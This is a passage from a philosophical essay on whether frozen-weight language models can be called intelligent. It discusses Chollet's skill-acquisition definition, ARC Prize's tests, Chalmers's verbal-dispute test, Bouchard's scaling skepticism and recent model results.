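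With the first meaning, the conclusion follows from the wording alone. The same is true if only the training process can count as an intelligent system. Suppose a shopkeeper writes every debt in a ledger because he can't keep the figures in his head. If "memory" means only what a person keeps in their head, he has no memory for debts, but he can still look up what each customer owes and collect it.

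The argument is more tempting, but also worse, when it mixes the first two meanings. Someone could add that nobody can give credit without a memory for debts, so the shopkeeper can't give credit. But in that premise, a memory for debts has to mean being able to find out who owes what, which the ledger makes possible. Similarly, step 1 of the argument about frozen models is plausible if a system may acquire skills by any means, while step 2 is certain only if acquiring a skill means changing weights. Each premise looks good by itself, but together they don't support the conclusion because the meaning changes between them, which is equivocation rather than circularity.

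On the third meaning, step 2 is true of a model that keeps no notes, because it retains nothing once its context is gone. But Chollet's formula doesn't support a version of step 1 that requires lasting gains, and the case of Henry Molaison counts against it. There may still be good reasons to care about lasting gains, but they concern the requirements of work more than the nature of intelligence.

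### Whether the goalposts have moved

The opposite complaint, a version of McCorduck's "AI effect", is that skeptics change the definition whenever a machine satisfies it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer imagines taking today's systems back to 1995, when he thinks most people would have called their intelligence humanlike. The article also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people change the definition to keep humanity distinct.

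Changing a test after a machine passes it can be legitimate. Deep Blue, for example, gave researchers a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence. A change is suspicious if the only reason for it is that a machine has passed. It is easier to defend if the reason would have been just as good before the machine passed, and easiest if people stated the standard in advance.

ARC Prize has a fairly good record in this respect. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It looks for tasks that are "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" and treats them as evidence of a gap between current AI and AGI. As long as such tasks remain, AI has not reached AGI by this definition. Each new test samples the same enormous range of skills, so ARC Prize can replace its tests without changing its definition.

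When Astra scored 99.9 percent, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalization but declined to call Astra AGI. It pointed out that, at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it had said a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". This is a sound reply to the charge that it changed its verdict afterwards. Declining to call Astra AGI also fits the definition, because success at some skills can't establish the ability to acquire every skill. ARC Prize's reasons, such as the games' fixed rules and definite goals, have nothing to do with frozen weights.

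The reply leaves a different problem. If the standard is "any skill a human can" acquire, a critic who searches long enough may always find one more task that people learn more easily. ARC Prize could make its definition easier to test by saying now what evidence would convince it that AGI had arrived, such as independent teams spending a year trying to invent such a task and failing.

ARC Prize is also exploring how to test for open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Hardly anyone finds either easy. If a model failed a test that most people would also fail, the result would not reveal a gap between the model and an ordinary person. ARC Prize says only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, but this describes what humanity has achieved over centuries better than what a typical person could do in a test session. Tests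 of innovation may well be worth having, but they would need a different justification from the puzzles and games.

### The argument without the word "intelligence"

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to tell how much of a disagreement is about words. He begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes around the squirrel, but they agree about where both are at every moment, so they disagree only about what "going around" means.

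Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can usually drop the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed someone. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet". The test can fail for words so basic that no others can replace them, but that is not a problem here, since Chollet defines intelligence in other words.

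Chalmers suggests giving each side its own term in disputes about what something is. Let intelligence₁ be Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, and let intelligence₂ be the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can, the definition Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from in their *Nature* comment. Both sides could agree that some frozen models have a good deal of intelligence₂ and less intelligence₁ than people. To that extent, their disagreement is verbal. They might still have a factual disagreement about whether a system with plenty of intelligence₂ but little intelligence₁ could cope with a job whose demands keep changing.

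Banning the word has a drastic effect on the argument about frozen models. Step 1 disappears, because it only said what intelligence is. Step 3, the conclusion that a frozen model is not intelligent, becomes a repetition of step 2. Step 2 itself is in trouble because of Astra. But a defender can retreat to the claim that whatever a frozen model learns is too shallow or too short-lived to be enough for most jobs. The argument then becomes:

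1. Whatever a frozen model learns in use has to stay in its context or its notes.
2. Most human work requires learning that context and notes cannot provide.
3. So no frozen model could match people across most work.

The first premise follows from what "frozen" means, if notes include any files and programs the model saves. The second is what remains of step 4, the claim that only a system efficient at acquiring skills could match people across most work. It is an empirical claim that doesn't depend on how "intelligent" is defined.

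Chalmers allows that words sometimes matter anyway, for instance in laws and contracts. Scientific American reports that under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts has to verify the claim. The panel can't dismiss the question as verbal, because large sums may depend on its answer. But it has to work out what "AGI" means in the contract, and Chollet's definition, which he designed to guide research, has no special authority there.

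### The case that work demands lasting learning

Chollet says that measuring skill at a task is entirely appropriate if we only want the system to perform the task as specified, but not enough if the system has to deal with situations its makers did not plan for, or with changes in the task itself. Few jobs consist entirely of tasks that someone specified in advance, so the question is how much learning the rest of the work requires, and whether that learning has to last.

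*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) argues forcefully that general intelligence requires highly efficient skill acquisition. The essay, which first appeared on a forum as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. Its main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compares this with a deliberately exaggerated human player who practices 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. Even this player learns more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did.

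Bouchard thinks it also matters that AlphaStar then stopped learning while its opponents continued. Some top players have suggested that its win rate leveled off because the top league is small, so the same people played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. Bouchard thinks the machine has the advantage in a five-game match, but that the human would have it over a hundred games in a month. Much work resembles the longer match, because competitors respond to what a company does, and customers and regulations change.

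Bouchard's point about missing data may be stronger still. Because of privacy, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, and even professors of clinical psychology find it hard to show their students real ones. Important negotiations take place in private. A factory may have a machine that nobody has filmed or described online. Developers can't train a model on information they don't have, so in these cases the worker has to learn on the job.

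Developers might hope to compensate for slow learning with more training. Bouchard answers by citing the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning again by as much as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. If Ord is right, this is a serious obstacle to one way of improving models, but it doesn't rule out better methods that need less training.

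Bouchard mainly objects to inefficient learning rather than freezing, so the same objection would apply to an inefficient model that kept updating its weights. The argument about frozen models in particular depends on the further premise that they can't keep what they learn in their weights.

### The case that it does not

The comparison with AlphaStar concerns how much practice went into training one system for one game, not how quickly a language model can learn from its context after training. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. That comparison leaves out its vast training, but an employer would care mainly about how long the model takes to learn the job after it starts. However, the games are easier than most jobs in one important respect, because they have no human opponents who study the player and change their tactics.

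A model that already knows a lot also has less to learn. For example, one that has read most of the medical literature would need to learn much less in a new clinic than a student would. Chollet's formula counts that knowledge against the model, but the people running the clinic have no reason to.

Much of what remains could go into notes. Suppose an employee learns ten useful things a day, each taking 50 words to write down. Over 230 working days, that comes to 2,300 notes and 115,000 words, roughly the length of a long novel. Some context windows can hold many novels, so space is unlikely to be the main problem. But the notes may not capture everything an experienced employee has learned. A therapist could write down everything she has learned about when to stay silent, and a colleague who read it all might still get the timing wrong. Notes also don't answer the objection that a model can't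 build deep new concepts on top of one another from text alone.

Developers also keep replacing their models. ARC Prize tested three successive OpenAI models between July and November 2026. If this continues, each model's notes need to cover only the period until its successor arrives. A defender of step 4 could reply that the series of models learns but no frozen model in it does. That is correct, and it protects the conclusion, as worded, that no frozen model could match people across most work. But a company that subscribes to the series benefits from each new model, so it could learn little from the conclusion about which jobs AI could do.

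Bouchard's argument remains strong for private knowledge, which retraining does less to provide. The developer's next model will contain no more information about a particular clinic than the last one unless the clinic shares its records or has a copy of the model fine-tuned on them.

### What recent results add

OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the model can't simply have copied the answers from its training data. This is evidence that a frozen model can do at least some research. Bouchard's claim in November 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field now looks outdated.

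But mathematics is a favorable case. A problem may take only a page to state, mathematicians can check a proof, and a failed attempt wastes little except computing time. Mathematics is also one of the subjects in which Chollet and colleagues expect reasoning models to be reliable. A mathematician who solves one problem may develop methods that she uses for the next ten years. We can't tell whether a model could do the same from the fact that it solved some open problems.

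OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a game that takes most people dozens of hours. This shows that a frozen model can keep a long project going. It is weaker evidence that such a model can learn new things and retain them, because the game came out in 2004 and detailed player guides may well have been in the training data.

Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence about learning, since the scored games were secret, and they show how much a model depends on its record. ARC Prize compared 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved both with its reasoning preserved and with only its own notes. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens and took well under a third of the time overall. A model with a poor record apparently uses much of its effort to work things out again. In a job that lasted for months, the harness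 would have to compress or discard most of the record, so the model might have to repeat much more work. But software like the programs Astra wrote for individual games could be kept from one day to the next without changing the weights.

Together, these results make step 4 look false for self-contained problems with checkable answers, but leave it plausible for work that depends on private knowledge, long relationships or opponents who adapt. The argument needs work of the second kind to make up most of what people do, and nobody has shown this. Bouchard's figure of less than one in a thousand therefore seems far too confident. It also requires near certainty that developers will not find a way to make models learn more efficiently before the end of 2032.

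A better test would give the same job to new human employees and to a frozen model that keeps notes, and compare them every month for six months. If the people began behind the model and overtook it, or kept pulling further ahead, step 4 would have strong support. If the model improved as quickly as they did, the step would be hard to defend. The comparison in the first week would matter least, because the model might start ahead through prior knowledge alone.

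### Harm does not depend on the word

How much harm a frozen model can do depends on what it can do, what it has access to, and what it or its users are trying to achieve, not on whether it counts as intelligent. A computer worm can shut down a hospital without learning anything. Suppose a frozen model acquired all its skill at breaking into computers during training. Chollet's formula would give it a score near zero for that task, but the low score wouldn't make it any less effective at breaking in.

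Fixed weights do matter for safety in another way. People who test a model before its release know that its weights will stay the same afterwards, although its context, notes and tools may change what it does. If the model kept updating its weights in use, they would have to keep testing it. This advantage does not depend on whether anyone calls the model intelligent.
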